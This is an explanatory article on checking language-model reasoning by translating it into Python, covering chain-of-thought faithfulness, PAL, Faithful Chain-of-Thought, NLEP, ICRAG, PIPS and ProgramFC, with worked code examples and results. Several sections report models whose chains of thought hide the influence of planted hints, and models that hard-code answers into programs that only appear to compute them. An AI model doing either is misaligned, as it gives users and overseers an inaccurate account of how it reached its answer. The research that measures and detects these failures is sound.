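# Python programs as a formal language for checking the reasoning of language models

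## Why reasoning is turned into Python, and what running it can verify

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually answer multi-step questions by first writing out the steps in ordinary language. People can read those steps, but software has no fixed rule for deciding whether one English sentence follows from another. One way around this is to have the model restate the claim or argument as a program in Python, a widely used programming language, and then run the program. This gives a definite result and a record of how it was reached. It is harder to tell how much the result proves about the original claim, because whoever or whatever wrote the program and supplied its facts may have made mistakes.

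### Chains of thought

The written steps are usually called a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defined it as a series of intermediate steps in natural language that lead to the final output. In one of its examples, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model prompted only with questions and their bare answers replied 27. When the prompt included a worked example, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and got 9. Later "reasoning models" were trained to write long chains without a worked example.

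Writing out reasoning steps tends to raise accuracy, but the steps can still be wrong. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote "fluent but illogical" chains of reasoning and did worse with them than without. They also read 50 chains in which Google's LaMDA model had reached a wrong answer to a school maths problem. Of these, 46 percent had minor faults, such as a calculator error or a missing step, and 54 percent had major errors of meaning or coherence.

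A correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning either. Of 50 chains with a correct answer, Wei and colleagues found two that had reached it by coincidence. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a much higher rate. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, between 50 and 69 percent of correct answers came with flawed reasoning. Part of the difference is probably due to how flaws were counted, since the later work classed every chain below 0.8 on a numerical score as flawed. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a plausible way for flawed reasoning to end in a correct answer, in which a derivation breaks down and then jumps to the right number. When the researchers made models give only a final answer, the right one was often among the top candidates, and most often for the problems where these jumps occurred,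 most likely because the answers had appeared in their training data.

The chain may also have little to do with how the model produced its answer. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a maths problem where the model answers "0" although no 0 appears in its steps. The paper distinguishes a plausible chain, which looks convincing to people, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer.

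*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested the link by altering one step in chains that had led to correct answers, deleting everything after it and letting the model continue. On easy school maths, the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma-2 reached the correct answer without remarking on the altered step in 94.5 percent of cases, and only 3.9 percent of continuations carried the error through to a wrong answer. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, 40.9 percent did. A separate model labelled the continuations, and its instructions strongly affected how many were classed as silently passing over the error rather than openly correcting it, but not the share of wrong answers. A flaw in the chain is therefore weak evidence of a wrong answer on easy tasks and much stronger evidence on hard ones.

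Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints in multiple-choice questions given to 12 models. When a hint changed a model's answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of cases, depending on the model. These rates are approximate, because different ways of classifying the same chains gave results up to 12.9 points apart, but no model's chains acknowledged every influence.

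### Why prose resists a mechanical check

Arithmetic has rules that settle whether a step is allowed, but Pham, Le and Luu (2026) point out in *GRACE* that errors in prose are errors of meaning, and finding them takes judgement. They had ten models write about 160,000 chains of reasoning about given passages of text, and three other models judge whether the passage supported each step. The three judges were unanimous on 79.2 percent of steps. On the rest, at least one judge was wrong, and no rule identifies which. Pham and colleagues then built a deliberately hard test set for human annotators from the chains on which the judges disagreed. In that set, 49.5 percent of the chains with at least one unsupported step still ended in the right answer.

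Prose also leaves things out. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, examined solutions to logic problems in which people had listed the premises behind every step. A language model translated the steps into logical formulas, and software checked whether each one followed from the premises its writer had cited. In 230 cases it did not. But 191 of those steps did follow once the software had all the premises of the problem to work with, so the usual fault was a missing or mistaken citation and not an unsupported claim. A human reader fills such a gap without noticing it. A mechanical checker cannot tell a gap from a mistake until someone writes down what is missing. (Real mistakes turned up too: of the 39 steps that still failed, 21 were errors in the human reasoning.)

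A formal language is less ambiguous than a natural one. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives this as the reason for moving reasoning steps into Python or mathematical logic. For example, a Python program stops with an error if it uses an undefined name, but nothing stops an English paragraph from using an undefined term.

### From scratchpads to running code

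The first attempts to combine the two kinds of writing had the language model run the code itself. In 2021 models could already write simple programs, but they were poor at predicting what a program would output. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) gave them a "scratchpad", a stretch of text for intermediate results. To add 29 and 57, the model wrote down each column and each carry. To run a Python program, it wrote a trace, which listed the lines in the order they were executed and, after each one, the program state (the current values of all the variables). On small artificial programs, a model trained on such traces predicted the right output 41.5 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for one that predicted the output directly.

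Even a small chance of error at each step can make a long calculation unreliable. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that gets each addition right with probability 0.9. Its chance of getting 50 additions in a row right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. In the paper's method, the model writes a program, and an interpreter, the software that executes Python code, runs it exactly as written. With Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, this raised accuracy on school maths problems from 63.1 to 71.6 percent, and on questions about company finances, which are full of large numbers, from 40.4 to 64.5 percent. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) divides the work in much the same way, and Lyu and colleagues soon extended the approach to other formal languages.

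This division of labor is still used with newer models. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a "knowing-doing gap" in more recent models, which can write a correct algorithm but then make mistakes when they carry it out in text. Running the algorithm in an interpreter avoids these mistakes. Current models routinely write and run code. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* documentation describes models that rewrite failing code until it runs, and Anthropic lets Claude decide whether running code would help with a question.

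### Seven fruits

A small example shows what a run can and cannot settle. It comes from Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Code*. Someone has an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums, and wants to know how many fruits that makes. The program in the paper computes the number. With a small change it checks a claim instead, in this case "I have seven fruits":

```python
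items = {"orange": 1, "violin": 1, "peach": 2, "apple": 1, "pepper": 1, "plum": 3}
total = 0
for item in items:
    if is_fruit(item):
        total += items[item]
print(total == 7)
```

The first line pairs each item with its quantity. The loop then goes through the items one at a time and adds the quantity to `total` whenever `is_fruit` returns True. The last line prints True if the total is seven and False otherwise. `is_fruit` is a helper function, a named function that the program calls for one sub-task. Python has no such function built in, so its answers have to come from somewhere else; in Chain of Code a language model supplies them whenever the interpreter cannot run a line. If the pepper counts as a vegetable, which a cook would accept and a botanist would not, the trace looks like this:

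| Item | Quantity | `is_fruit` returns | `total` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| orange | 1 | True | 1 |
| violin | 1 | False | 1 |
| peach | 2 | True | 3 |
| apple | 1 | True | 4 |
| pepper | 1 | False | 4 |
| plum | 3 | True | 7 |

When the program prints True, this verifies the claim if the program means the same as the claim, the helper's answers are true, and the interpreter runs the program correctly. The interpreter guarantees only the last of these conditions.

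Running a program does not verify that it means the same thing as the sentence it translates. Had the model written `total += 1` in the fifth line, the program would count kinds of fruit, arrive at four and print False about a true claim. Had it written `total >= 7`, the program would also print True for a bag of nine fruits. Whether "I have seven fruits" rules out nine is a question about English that the code cannot settle. Both faulty versions run without an error message, so a model that rewrites its code only until it runs would leave them unchanged. Translation into logic has the same limitation. *Logic-LM* (2023), which passes logic problems to an automatic reasoner, claims faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Ansari and Liza roughly estimated the risk by reviewing 50 random steps that had passed their logical check, and in four of them the formula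 did not match the sentence.

Running the sums in an interpreter keeps arithmetic errors from accumulating, but it doesn't check the helper's answers. If `is_fruit("pepper")` returns True, the total is eight and the program prints False, even though every line ran correctly. Chen and colleagues' calculation for repeated additions applies here too. If each of the six calls is right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, all six are right with probability 0.98⁶, or about 0.89.

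Given the same program and the same helper answers, the interpreter produces the same total every time, and that total is guaranteed to follow from the program's lines. A chain of thought in prose lacks this guarantee, as the answer "0" in Lyu and colleagues' example showed. The guarantee covers only the execution of the finished program. Why the model wrote that program rather than another is still unclear, and Lyu and colleagues state that they do not claim to make the translation step interpretable.

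The example also shows that a correct answer can come from an incorrect chain. An answer is correct if it matches the facts, whereas a chain is correct if every step in it is true or follows from what came before. Suppose the helper makes two mistakes, rejecting the apple and accepting the pepper. The total is then 1 + 2 + 1 + 3, which is seven again, so the program prints True and the output alone looks like a success. But the trace has a line in which `is_fruit("apple")` returned False, and a reader can find that line and dispute it. The reader also knows that this step contributed to the result, because the interpreter used the value it returned.

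### Entailment, solvers and theorem provers

A run of the fruit program covers only one bag, so it is less general than entailment in logic. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every situation where the premises are true. For example, "I have three plums" and "every plum is a fruit" together entail "I have at least three fruits", whatever else is in the bag.

Ansari and Liza used a solver called Z3 to test whether a step followed from its premises. A solver is software that decides whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. They gave Z3 the premises together with the denial of the step; if no situation satisfies that combination, the premises entail the step. Premises that contradict each other pass this test for any conclusion, because no situation satisfies them, so Ansari and Liza separately checked that the premises were consistent.

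A theorem prover is software that finds or checks a proof from stated premises. Lean, a theorem prover that mathematicians use, accepts a proof only if each step follows by its rules. It too needs a formal text, but people mostly write proofs in ordinary language. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that produces Lean code from such proofs. Experts judged 56 of the 137 proofs in its user studies to be fully correct. The system reported an error in 11 of those and marked another 4 as incomplete, so about a quarter of the correct proofs failed the check.

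## Translating a claim or an argument into a program

A claim or an argument is easier to translate into Python than into Lean, because a Python program doesn't have to contain a proof. It only has to encode the facts, apply the rules to them and compute whether the claim is true. The translator, usually a language model, still has to decide how to express each phrase of the original in code.

### From sentences to code

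Take a short argument about a library with three members. Anyone with an overdue book owes a fine. Ana's book is three days late, while Ben and Cleo have nothing overdue. Ana and Cleo are students. Therefore some of the students owe a fine, but not all of them. One possible translation is this:

```python
members = [
    {"name": "Ana", "student": True, "days_late": 3},
    {"name": "Ben", "student": False, "days_late": 0},
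    {"name": "Cleo", "student": True, "days_late": 0},
]

def owes_fine(member):
    if member["days_late"] > 0:
        return True
    return False

some_students = False
all_students = True
for member in members:
    if member["student"]:
        if owes_fine(member):
            some_students = True
        else:
            all_students = False

assert some_students and not all_students
```

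The facts go into a data structure, in this case a list with one dictionary, a set of labeled values, for each member. The rule becomes a conditional, the `if` inside `owes_fine`. "Some" and "all" become a loop over the members. `some_students` starts as False and becomes True if the loop finds a student with a fine. `all_students` starts as True and becomes False if the loop finds a student without one. The conclusion becomes an assertion, a line that stops the program with an error if its condition is false. Ana makes `some_students` True, Cleo makes `all_students` False, and the program ends without an error. The fruit program checks its conclusion with a comparison, `total == 7`, and prints the result instead of stopping if it is false.

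Even this translation settles questions that the English leaves open. The function returns False for everyone without an overdue book, though some of them might owe fines for other reasons, such as a damaged book. This is the closed-world assumption, under which anything the program doesn't record as true counts as false. If the list contained no students, `all_students` would stay True, which matches the convention in logic but not what most people mean by "all the students owe a fine". Another translator could reasonably have made different choices, and the program's output doesn't reveal that there were any to make.

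### PAL, Faithful Chain-of-Thought and NLEP

PAL (Gao et al., 2022) gets a model to write such programs by including a few examples in the prompt. Each example pairs a question with a program and leaves out the answer. In one, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, so the program sets `money_initial = 23`, `bagels = 5` and `bagel_cost = 3`, then multiplies and subtracts. In another, the program stores a row of coloured objects as a list, loops through it to find the stress ball, and looks up the colour of the object to its right.

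With the Codex model, PAL solved 72.0 percent of a standard set of school maths problems, compared with 65.6 percent for a chain of thought. When Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits, PAL solved 61.2 percent and the chain of thought 23.1 percent. In 16 of the 25 chains of thought they compared, the steps were nearly identical to those for the original problem, so the model had mostly failed at the arithmetic rather than the plan. Accuracy on the original problems fell to 23.2 percent when the model had to predict the output of its own program without an interpreter, so most of PAL's benefit came from running the code.

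Variable names make no difference to the interpreter, but they can affect the model's accuracy. In one comparison on maths word problems, replacing names like `bagel_cost` with single letters lowered accuracy from 71.8 to 59.0 percent, below the 63.1 percent for chain of thought. Adding comments that explained the letters raised accuracy to 69.0 percent. Descriptive names presumably help the model keep track of what each number stands for. They also help human readers, although a variable with a clear name can still hold the wrong value.

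Translating a question into a program can involve judgements that don't appear as steps in the program. One PAL example asks how many vegetables there are among a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower, a lettuce, two tables, a cabbage, two onions and three fridges. The program lists the vegetables and their quantities in a dictionary, then adds up the quantities. The items were classified when the dictionary was written, before the program ran. The fruit program classified them with `is_fruit` as it ran, so its trace recorded the decision for each item. Here a reader can only find a misclassified item by comparing the dictionary with the question.

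Lyu and colleagues designed Faithful Chain-of-Thought (2023) with such readers in mind. The model first breaks the question into subquestions, which it writes as English comments, and puts code under each one. Every comment also records which earlier subquestions it depends on and which words of the original support it. For a car park with 3 cars where 2 more arrive, the result looks roughly like this:

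```python
# 1. How many cars are there in the beginning?
#    (independent, support: "there are 3 cars")
cars_start = 3
# 2. How many cars arrive?
#    (independent, support: "2 more cars arrive")
cars_arriving = 2
# 3. How many cars are in the parking lot?
#    (depends on 1 and 2)
answer = cars_start + cars_arriving
```

A deterministic program then computes the answer from the code. For maths, that program is the Python interpreter. For some other tasks, Lyu and colleagues used a planner, a small engine for family relationships, or Datalog, a language for logical facts and rules. With Codex, the method beat an ordinary chain of thought on 9 of 10 datasets. Accuracy rose from 63.3 to 72.3 percent on school maths and from 59.9 to 81.6 percent on questions about dates.

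The exception was StrategyQA, a set of questions like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", where accuracy fell from 72.5 to 63.0 percent. Faulty Datalog syntax accounted for 29 percent of the errors on questions that only the chain of thought got right. Lyu and colleagues also suggest that the hard part of many of these questions is knowing the facts, which a solver doesn't supply.

The comments are a weak safeguard because the interpreter skips them, and in the main experiments nothing ensured that the code did what the comment above it described. In a follow-up test, removing the comments made little difference to accuracy on three of the four datasets but greatly reduced it on puzzles about family relationships.

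*Natural Language Embedded Programs for Hybrid Language Symbolic Reasoning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) goes further in separating knowledge from reasoning. In a natural language embedded program (NLEP), the model imports any libraries it needs, writes the relevant knowledge as a data structure, defines functions that solve the problem, and prints an answer in English. To find US presidents born on a Monday, for example, an NLEP lists each president's date of birth and the start of his term, and uses Python's date library to work out the weekday. A reader can check the dates against an encyclopaedia without understanding the rest of the program.

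This fixed structure also let Zhang and colleagues reuse the same examples for many kinds of problem. With these prompts, GPT-4 averaged 91.6 percent on six mathematical and symbolic tasks using NLEPs, compared with 83.9 percent using Program of Thoughts and 57.2 percent using chain of thought. The order was the same with the weaker GPT-3.5, but NLEPs averaged only 69.6 percent, so translation quality depends heavily on the model's programming ability.

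### Looking up what the program needs

In all three methods the facts come from the question or from the model's memory. That is a problem for legal and medical questions, which often turn on a rule or finding that the question doesn't mention. Chen and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Codifying Natural Language Tasks*, let the model look things up while it is still writing the program. Their system, ICRAG, works in a loop:

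1. The model drafts a program from the question, and a search over a collection of documents returns text and code related to the question.
2. The model revises the program in the light of what the search returned. It also writes a short query for anything that is still missing.
3. The system runs the query, and the model revises again.
4. When the model returns a program without a query, the loop stops and the system executes the program.

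The documents include statutes, medical textbooks and research abstracts, depending on the task. A second collection holds problems from the same benchmark, excluding the question being tested. The answers to these problems are known, and a model has turned the problems into short programs. Three rounds or fewer were enough for 96 percent of questions.

One of the paper's examples concerns the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a US law that allows debt collectors to call people only between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. ABC Bank, which made the original loan, calls John Doe at 6:30 a.m. and 10:15 p.m. under the name "North Shore Recovery Services". The correct answer is that the bank has violated the Act.

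The first draft contains only the rule about hours. It tests whether `call_time`, set to 6.5, is below 8 or above 21, and prints "FDCPA violation". This is the correct answer, but the program would print the same thing for anyone who phones at that hour.

The search then returns a rule that the Act covers third-party debt collectors and exempts original creditors. The model adds the line `is_debt_collector = not is_original_creditor` and requires both conditions. Since ABC Bank is the original creditor, the second version incorrectly prints "No violation".

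Next the model asks for "false-name in FDCPA" and gets the rule that a creditor who conceals or misrepresents its identity counts as a collector. Slightly rearranged, and with the facts of the case filled in, the third version reads:

```python
call_time = 6.5
is_original_creditor = True
caller_alias = "North Shore Recovery Services"
real_entity = "ABC Bank"

outside_hours = call_time < 8 or call_time > 21
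uses_false_name = caller_alias != real_entity
is_debt_collector = uses_false_name or not is_original_creditor
if outside_hours and is_debt_collector:
    print("FDCPA violation")
else:
    print("No violation")
```

This prints "FDCPA violation", now for the right reason. The second version contains more of the law than the first but gives the wrong answer, so someone who judged the drafts by their output alone would have kept the first. The loop can't check its output against the right answer, because nobody has given that answer to the system. It stops when the model finds nothing more to look up, and a model that stopped after one revision would have delivered the wrong verdict. The final version can still make mistakes, because `!=` compares the two names character by character. A bank that introduced itself as "A.B.C. Bank" would count as using a false name.

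Chen and Tanaka-Ishii compared ICRAG with other methods on 13 benchmarks in mathematics, law, medicine, causal reasoning and general puzzles, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-Mini. The average accuracies make it possible to see roughly what code and retrieval each contribute:

| Method | Looks things up | Writes a program | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | no | no | 0.55 |
| Chain of thought | no | no | 0.60 |
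| Chain of Code | no | yes | 0.62 |
| Chain of thought with repeated retrieval | yes | no | 0.69 |
| ICRAG | yes | yes | 0.73 |

ICRAG raised accuracy from 0.55 with direct answers to 0.73, a gain of 18 percentage points. The paper reports this as a 32.7 percent improvement and at one point calls it an absolute gain, but 32.7 percent is the relative gain. Repeated retrieval without any code achieves 14 of the 18 points, and writing a program adds the other 4.

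How much retrieval helps varies a lot by subject. On PubMedQA, which asks about the findings of medical studies, a program without retrieval scored lower than a direct answer (0.27 against 0.32), while retrieval in prose scored 0.71 and ICRAG 0.77. On school maths, where there is little to look up, the one-pass program scored 0.96 and ICRAG 0.97. GPT-4o-Mini is a small model from 2024, and a model that knows more law and medicine would probably gain less from retrieval.

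### Programs that run and mean something else

Retrieval can supply a missing rule, but it can't make the model represent the question properly. The clearest failure in Chen and Tanaka-Ishii's paper is a program for Corr2Cause, a benchmark that gives statistical relationships between variables and asks whether some causal claim follows from them. The program begins like this:

```python
A = True
B = True
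C = True
D = True
E = True
if A and B and C and D and E:
    # B and E are independent given A
    if not (B and E):
        # B and E are independent given A and C
        if not (B and E):
            ...
```

The nesting continues through many more conditions of this kind, and only the innermost one leads to the line that prints "Yes".

In statistics, B and E are independent given A if, once we know A, learning B doesn't change the probability of E. The expression `not (B and E)` instead means that B and E are not both true. Two separate coin tosses are independent, yet both can come up heads. Heads and tails on a single toss can't both be true, but they are completely dependent, because knowing whether one is true tells us whether the other is. The translation also drops "given A" and "given A and C", so two different statistical facts become the same line of code.

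All five variables are True, so `B and E` is True and `not (B and E)` is False. The program therefore never gets past that condition and can't print "Yes", whatever the remaining lines contain. Every line is valid Python, and the comments on their own give a sensible list of the premises.

A second, illustrative Corr2Cause program in the same paper has the opposite defect. It records the premise as `A_correlates_with_B = True` but never uses that variable again, so changing it to False would not change the output. The program instead sets A, B and C to True, passes them to a function named `check_common_cause`, and prints "Yes". Because each question in the benchmark has only two possible answers, a program like this will often be right by luck.

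Smaller slips are harder to spot. The NLEP about presidents prints that Gerald Ford, Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton are the presidents "elected after 1950 and born on Mondays", and Zhang and colleagues present this as a correct answer. But the code checks when each president's term started, not whether he was elected, and Ford took office when Richard Nixon resigned and never won a presidential election. In another NLEP, GPT-4 copied the word "steelmake" from a list as "steelmaker", so the program correctly sorted a list containing the wrong word.

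A model can also invent the rule that its program applies. An illustrative ICRAG program decides whether two years of detention without trial violates the European Convention on Human Rights by comparing 24 months with a limit of 12. The comparison is correct, but the limit has no stated source, and a comment in the code describes it as a "hypothetical threshold".

### Programs with the answer written in

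Some programs do no reasoning and only print a verdict that the model reached before the program ran. Another illustrative ICRAG program checks the claim that green tea cures the common cold. It stores the phrase "no proven cure effect for cold" under "green tea", tests whether the phrase contains "no proven cure", and prints False.

In *Once Upon an Input*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash problems that a program could solve and asked for code in the style of Program of Thoughts. More than half of the resulting programs had the answer hard-coded, or written in as a fixed value. Another 6.3 percent had syntax errors, and 11.5 percent returned the wrong type of value, such as text where the question called for a number.

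In one example, the question is how many large objects in a picture are both in front of a cyan object and behind a brown ball. The program sets two counters to zero, describes the picture in comments, and then sets the counters to 2 and 1. It outputs 3, but the right answer is 1. All the reasoning is in the comments, which the interpreter can't check, and the 3 appears to be the sum of two counts rather than the number of objects that meet both conditions.

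Per-instance program synthesis (PIPS) makes the model separate the data from the program. The model first estimates whether the problem suits code, and answers in prose if it doesn't. Otherwise it extracts the relevant objects and their properties into a data structure, and writes a function that takes this structure as input. An evaluator, made up of a language model and an interpreter, then checks the function for bugs, wrong types and, in particular, code that doesn't use its input to compute the answer. If the evaluator finds a fault, the model revises the data or the program and the evaluator checks again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

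On problems suited to code, PIPS reduced hard-coded programs by up to 75.6 percent and faulty programs of all kinds by 65.1 percent. Accuracy rose by only 5.2 percentage points where PIPS had replaced a hard-coded answer, compared with 20.0 points where it had fixed a syntax error. This makes sense because a hard-coded answer is about as good as the model's own reasoning, which is often right. The main benefit of replacing a hard-coded answer is that running the program then provides evidence for the result.

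Even then, the data may be wrong. The repaired program for the picture lists five objects with coordinates and counts the large ones whose `x` value lies between those of the brown ball and the cyan object. It correctly returns 1, counting a yellow cube. But each object also has a `y` value, and the code does not establish which coordinate measures depth. If `y` does, with higher values closer to the viewer, the count is still 1, but the object is a green cube. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee that the data correctly represents the picture or text.

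Newer models seem to hard-code much less often, at least when the instructions tell them to leave the solving to the program. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models to translate scheduling, planning and logic problems into code. In 85 percent of cases, the model had already worked on the solution in its chain of thought. Yet of the 1,791 programs that ran, only 163 took any part of their answer from the chain of thought, and 47 were hard-coded outright. Forty of those 47 came from one model on one dataset. The result isn't directly comparable with the one for Gemini because the models, problems and instructions all differed.

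As expected, none of the 19 hard-coded programs that followed a wrong chain of thought was correct, while all 26 that followed a right one passed the usual test, which looks only at the output. Of the 84 programs that computed the answer afresh after a wrong chain of thought, 32 percent recovered from the mistake, but 37 programs printed the same wrong answer as the chain. Fresh computation therefore does not prove that a program is independent of the chain, since the model may have misread the problem once and carried the misreading into both.

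Warning the models not to solve the problem in advance reduced this behavior by only about a quarter. Amonkar and colleagues replaced the values in the problem with placeholders and gave the program the real values only when it ran. A model can hardly write in an answer that depends on numbers it hasn't been given, so this change removed 97 percent of the advance solving, with no loss of accuracy.

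Hard-coding can also be partial, with a single intermediate value taken from prose. In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026) describe this in models that alternate between text and code. The model makes an arithmetic mistake in the text and copies the result into the next block of code as a constant, where the interpreter cannot detect the mistake. They trained two small models to write one short plan and then do the rest in code. For the larger model, 99.2 percent of final answers to competition maths problems came from the interpreter's output.

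### Checking the translation

The easiest check is to run the program and ask for a new one if it raises an exception, an error that stops the program. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to three further attempts, which improved accuracy on two of their tasks by 12 and 15.6 percent. In Stein and colleagues' tests, retrying Program of Thoughts after exceptions raised the harmonic mean of its scores only from 0.095 to 0.098, while PIPS reached 0.171. The harmonic mean is a kind of average that a few very low scores pull down sharply.

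Retrying helps only when a bad program crashes, and many don't. On the hardest set of general puzzles in the ICRAG experiments, 12.7 percent of programs raised an exception but about 65 percent of the answers were wrong, so most of the wrong answers must have come from programs that ran without raising an exception.

Another check is to change the input and run the program again. This exposes a hard-coded program, because its output stays the same when it should change. Chen and Tanaka-Ishii did this for 50 programs per dataset and called the share of right outputs "correctness". It was 1.00 on school maths, compared with an original accuracy of 0.97, and 0.92 on Corr2Cause, compared with 0.83. The average over five datasets was 0.96, compared with 0.91. They conclude that the programs implemented the general method and did not just produce one answer. With only 50 programs, though, a measured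 0.92 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.81 to 0.97, so the apparent improvement on Corr2Cause may be noise.

The test also needs someone who knows what the new output should be. For the bagel problem, they can easily work it out by changing the price and redoing the sum. In the nested Corr2Cause program, setting B to False would make `not (B and E)` True, but there is no right answer to compare the output with, because the original question was about probabilities and "B is False" doesn't correspond to any change in it. Rerunning a program can test its arithmetic and logic once its variables mean something sensible, but it does little to show whether they do.

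Chen and Tanaka-Ishii argue that the test can't apply to legal cases at all. Their example is a program that grants overtime pay if someone has worked more than 40 hours. Suppose we enter 32 hours for a minor, whose limit is 30. The program prints "No overtime", which is wrong, but in their view this is a new case under a different rule and so not a fair test. Their view seems too strict, because an adult who has worked 38 hours falls under the same rule and would be a fair test. The minor's case is also useful because it shows that the program has no condition for age, but the main difficulty is that someone has to think of trying that case.

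The remaining check is for a person to read the program. Lyu and colleagues showed crowd workers chains that had led to correct answers and asked whether the reasoning was also correct. The workers approved more than 90 percent of the chains for maths, robot planning and sports questions, but only 66.7 percent for StrategyQA. One chain reached the correct answer that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but included the false statement that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. A reader who knows some geography can catch that error, but it would not have raised an exception or been exposed by a rerun.

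Readers also make mistakes. When Lyu and colleagues rechecked the chains that workers had rejected, they found that 8.3 percent of those for StrategyQA were fine, as were 41.7 percent of those for date questions and all of those for family relationships. On the date questions, workers had wrongly thought the code misused a Python library. A tired reader can also approve a bad program, especially if the code is long and the comments are good. The most complicated Corr2Cause program that ICRAG generated had a cyclomatic complexity of 142, which means roughly 142 independent paths through the code, and few people would follow them all.

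One can also have two models translate the same text separately and compare the results. *HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems in Chinese, combined this with several rounds of auditing and review by human experts. *HyperLogic* still warns that some errors may remain, including misreadings that both models share.

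## Helper functions and who answers them

How far a reader should trust a helper function's answer depends on where the answer came from. The fruit program's helper, for instance, could use ordinary code, stored information or a language model:

```python
def fruit_by_list(word):
    return word in {"orange", "peach", "apple", "plum"}

def fruit_by_lookup(word):
    return produce_table[word]["category"] == "fruit"

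def fruit_by_model(word):
    return ask_model(f"Is this a fruit: {word}? Reply True or False.") == "True"
```

`fruit_by_list` is ordinary code. Anyone can read its whole rule, and it always returns the same value for the same word. The reader only has to decide whether the rule is right. It wrongly returns False for a mango because its list omits mangoes. Ordinary code is best for arithmetic, dates and sorting because they have definite rules.

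`fruit_by_lookup` reads a record in a table. A reader can trust that the returned value matches the record, and can check the record. The record may be out of date or use a word in another sense. A botanist's table, for example, would list the pepper as a fruit. If the table has no entry for "violin", Python raises an error, so a missing record isn't mistaken for a "no". A document search is less exact because it returns passages that resemble the query, and an empty result doesn't show that no relevant passage exists.

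`fruit_by_model` makes a model-answered call, a helper call whose return value comes from a language model. It can handle words that are not on any list, and tasks nobody can write a rule for, such as recognising sarcasm. But the trace contains only the question and the reply, with no rule connecting them that a reader could inspect. The reply may also change between calls. The reply is best treated as one more claim that needs support.

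### ProgramFC

*Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents ProgramFC, a fact-checker whose programs consist almost entirely of helper calls. `Question` takes a question and returns a short answer. `Verify` takes a simple statement and returns True or False. `Predict` combines earlier results with "and", "or" and "not" to produce the verdict, which requires no model. Codex writes the program after seeing 20 examples, and FLAN-T5, a smaller model from Google, answers the `Question` and `Verify` calls.

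One of the paper's claims is that James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were both born in Canada. With the variables renamed, the program is:

```python
cameron_ok = Verify("James Cameron was born in Canada.")
director = Question("Who directed the film Interstellar?")
director_ok = Verify(f"{director} was born in Canada.")
label = Predict(cameron_ok and director_ok)
```

Cameron was born in Ontario, so the first line should give True. `Question` should return "Christopher Nolan", and the interpreter puts that name into the statement in the next call. Nolan was born in London, so `director_ok` and the verdict are both False. Because any one program may be faulty, Codex writes five for each claim and ProgramFC takes the majority verdict.

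Pan and colleagues tested ProgramFC on two sets of claims about Wikipedia content. HOVER has 1,126 claims that require linking two pieces of information ("two-hop" claims), 1,835 that require linking three and 1,039 that require linking four. FEVEROUS-S has 2,962 claims that sentences from Wikipedia can settle. In one setting, the helpers received the documents known to settle the claim. In another, they received the ten best paragraphs from a keyword search, and in a third, they relied only on the model's memory. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives true and false claims equal weight; guessing scores about 50.

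| Evidence | Method | HOVER, 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | FEVEROUS-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied | FLAN-T5 alone | 73.7 | 65.7 | 58.1 | 90.8 |
| Supplied | ProgramFC | 75.7 | 68.5 | 66.8 | 92.7 |
| Search | FLAN-T5 alone | 69.0 | 60.2 | 55.4 | 63.7 |
| Search | ProgramFC | 70.3 | 63.4 | 57.7 | 68.1 |
| Memory | FLAN-T5 alone | 48.3 | 52.1 | 51.1 | 55.2 |
| Memory | ProgramFC | 54.3 | 54.2 | 52.9 | 59.7 |

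Both rows of each pair use the same model to answer, so the difference comes from splitting up the claim. With the evidence supplied, the gain was 2 points on two-hop claims and almost 9 on four-hop claims. ProgramFC also beat all seven rival systems in seven of the eight comparisons with evidence. The exception was two-hop claims with supplied evidence, where a model trained on 885,242 labelled examples scored 77.2. Working from memory alone, every system scored close to chance on HOVER.

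Splitting the claim also improves the search. Nolan's name doesn't appear in the claim about *Interstellar*, so a search for the claim's words can easily miss the page about him. The program finds his name first, then uses it to search for his birthplace. On four-hop claims, searching step by step raised the share of relevant paragraphs found by 37.1 percent.

Annotators then examined 300 claims that ProgramFC had got wrong, 100 at each depth. None of the programs had a syntax error. In 71 percent of the two-hop failures, the program was correct but a helper gave a wrong answer. This was true of only 23 percent of the four-hop failures. The rest had a faulty program, most often one with the wrong structure. In a simpler error, the program for the claim that *Bitter Jester* and *The Future of Food* are not both documentaries about food left out the "not". Better helpers would therefore have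 fixed most of the errors on two-hop claims but few of those on four-hop claims, at least with Codex as the translator.

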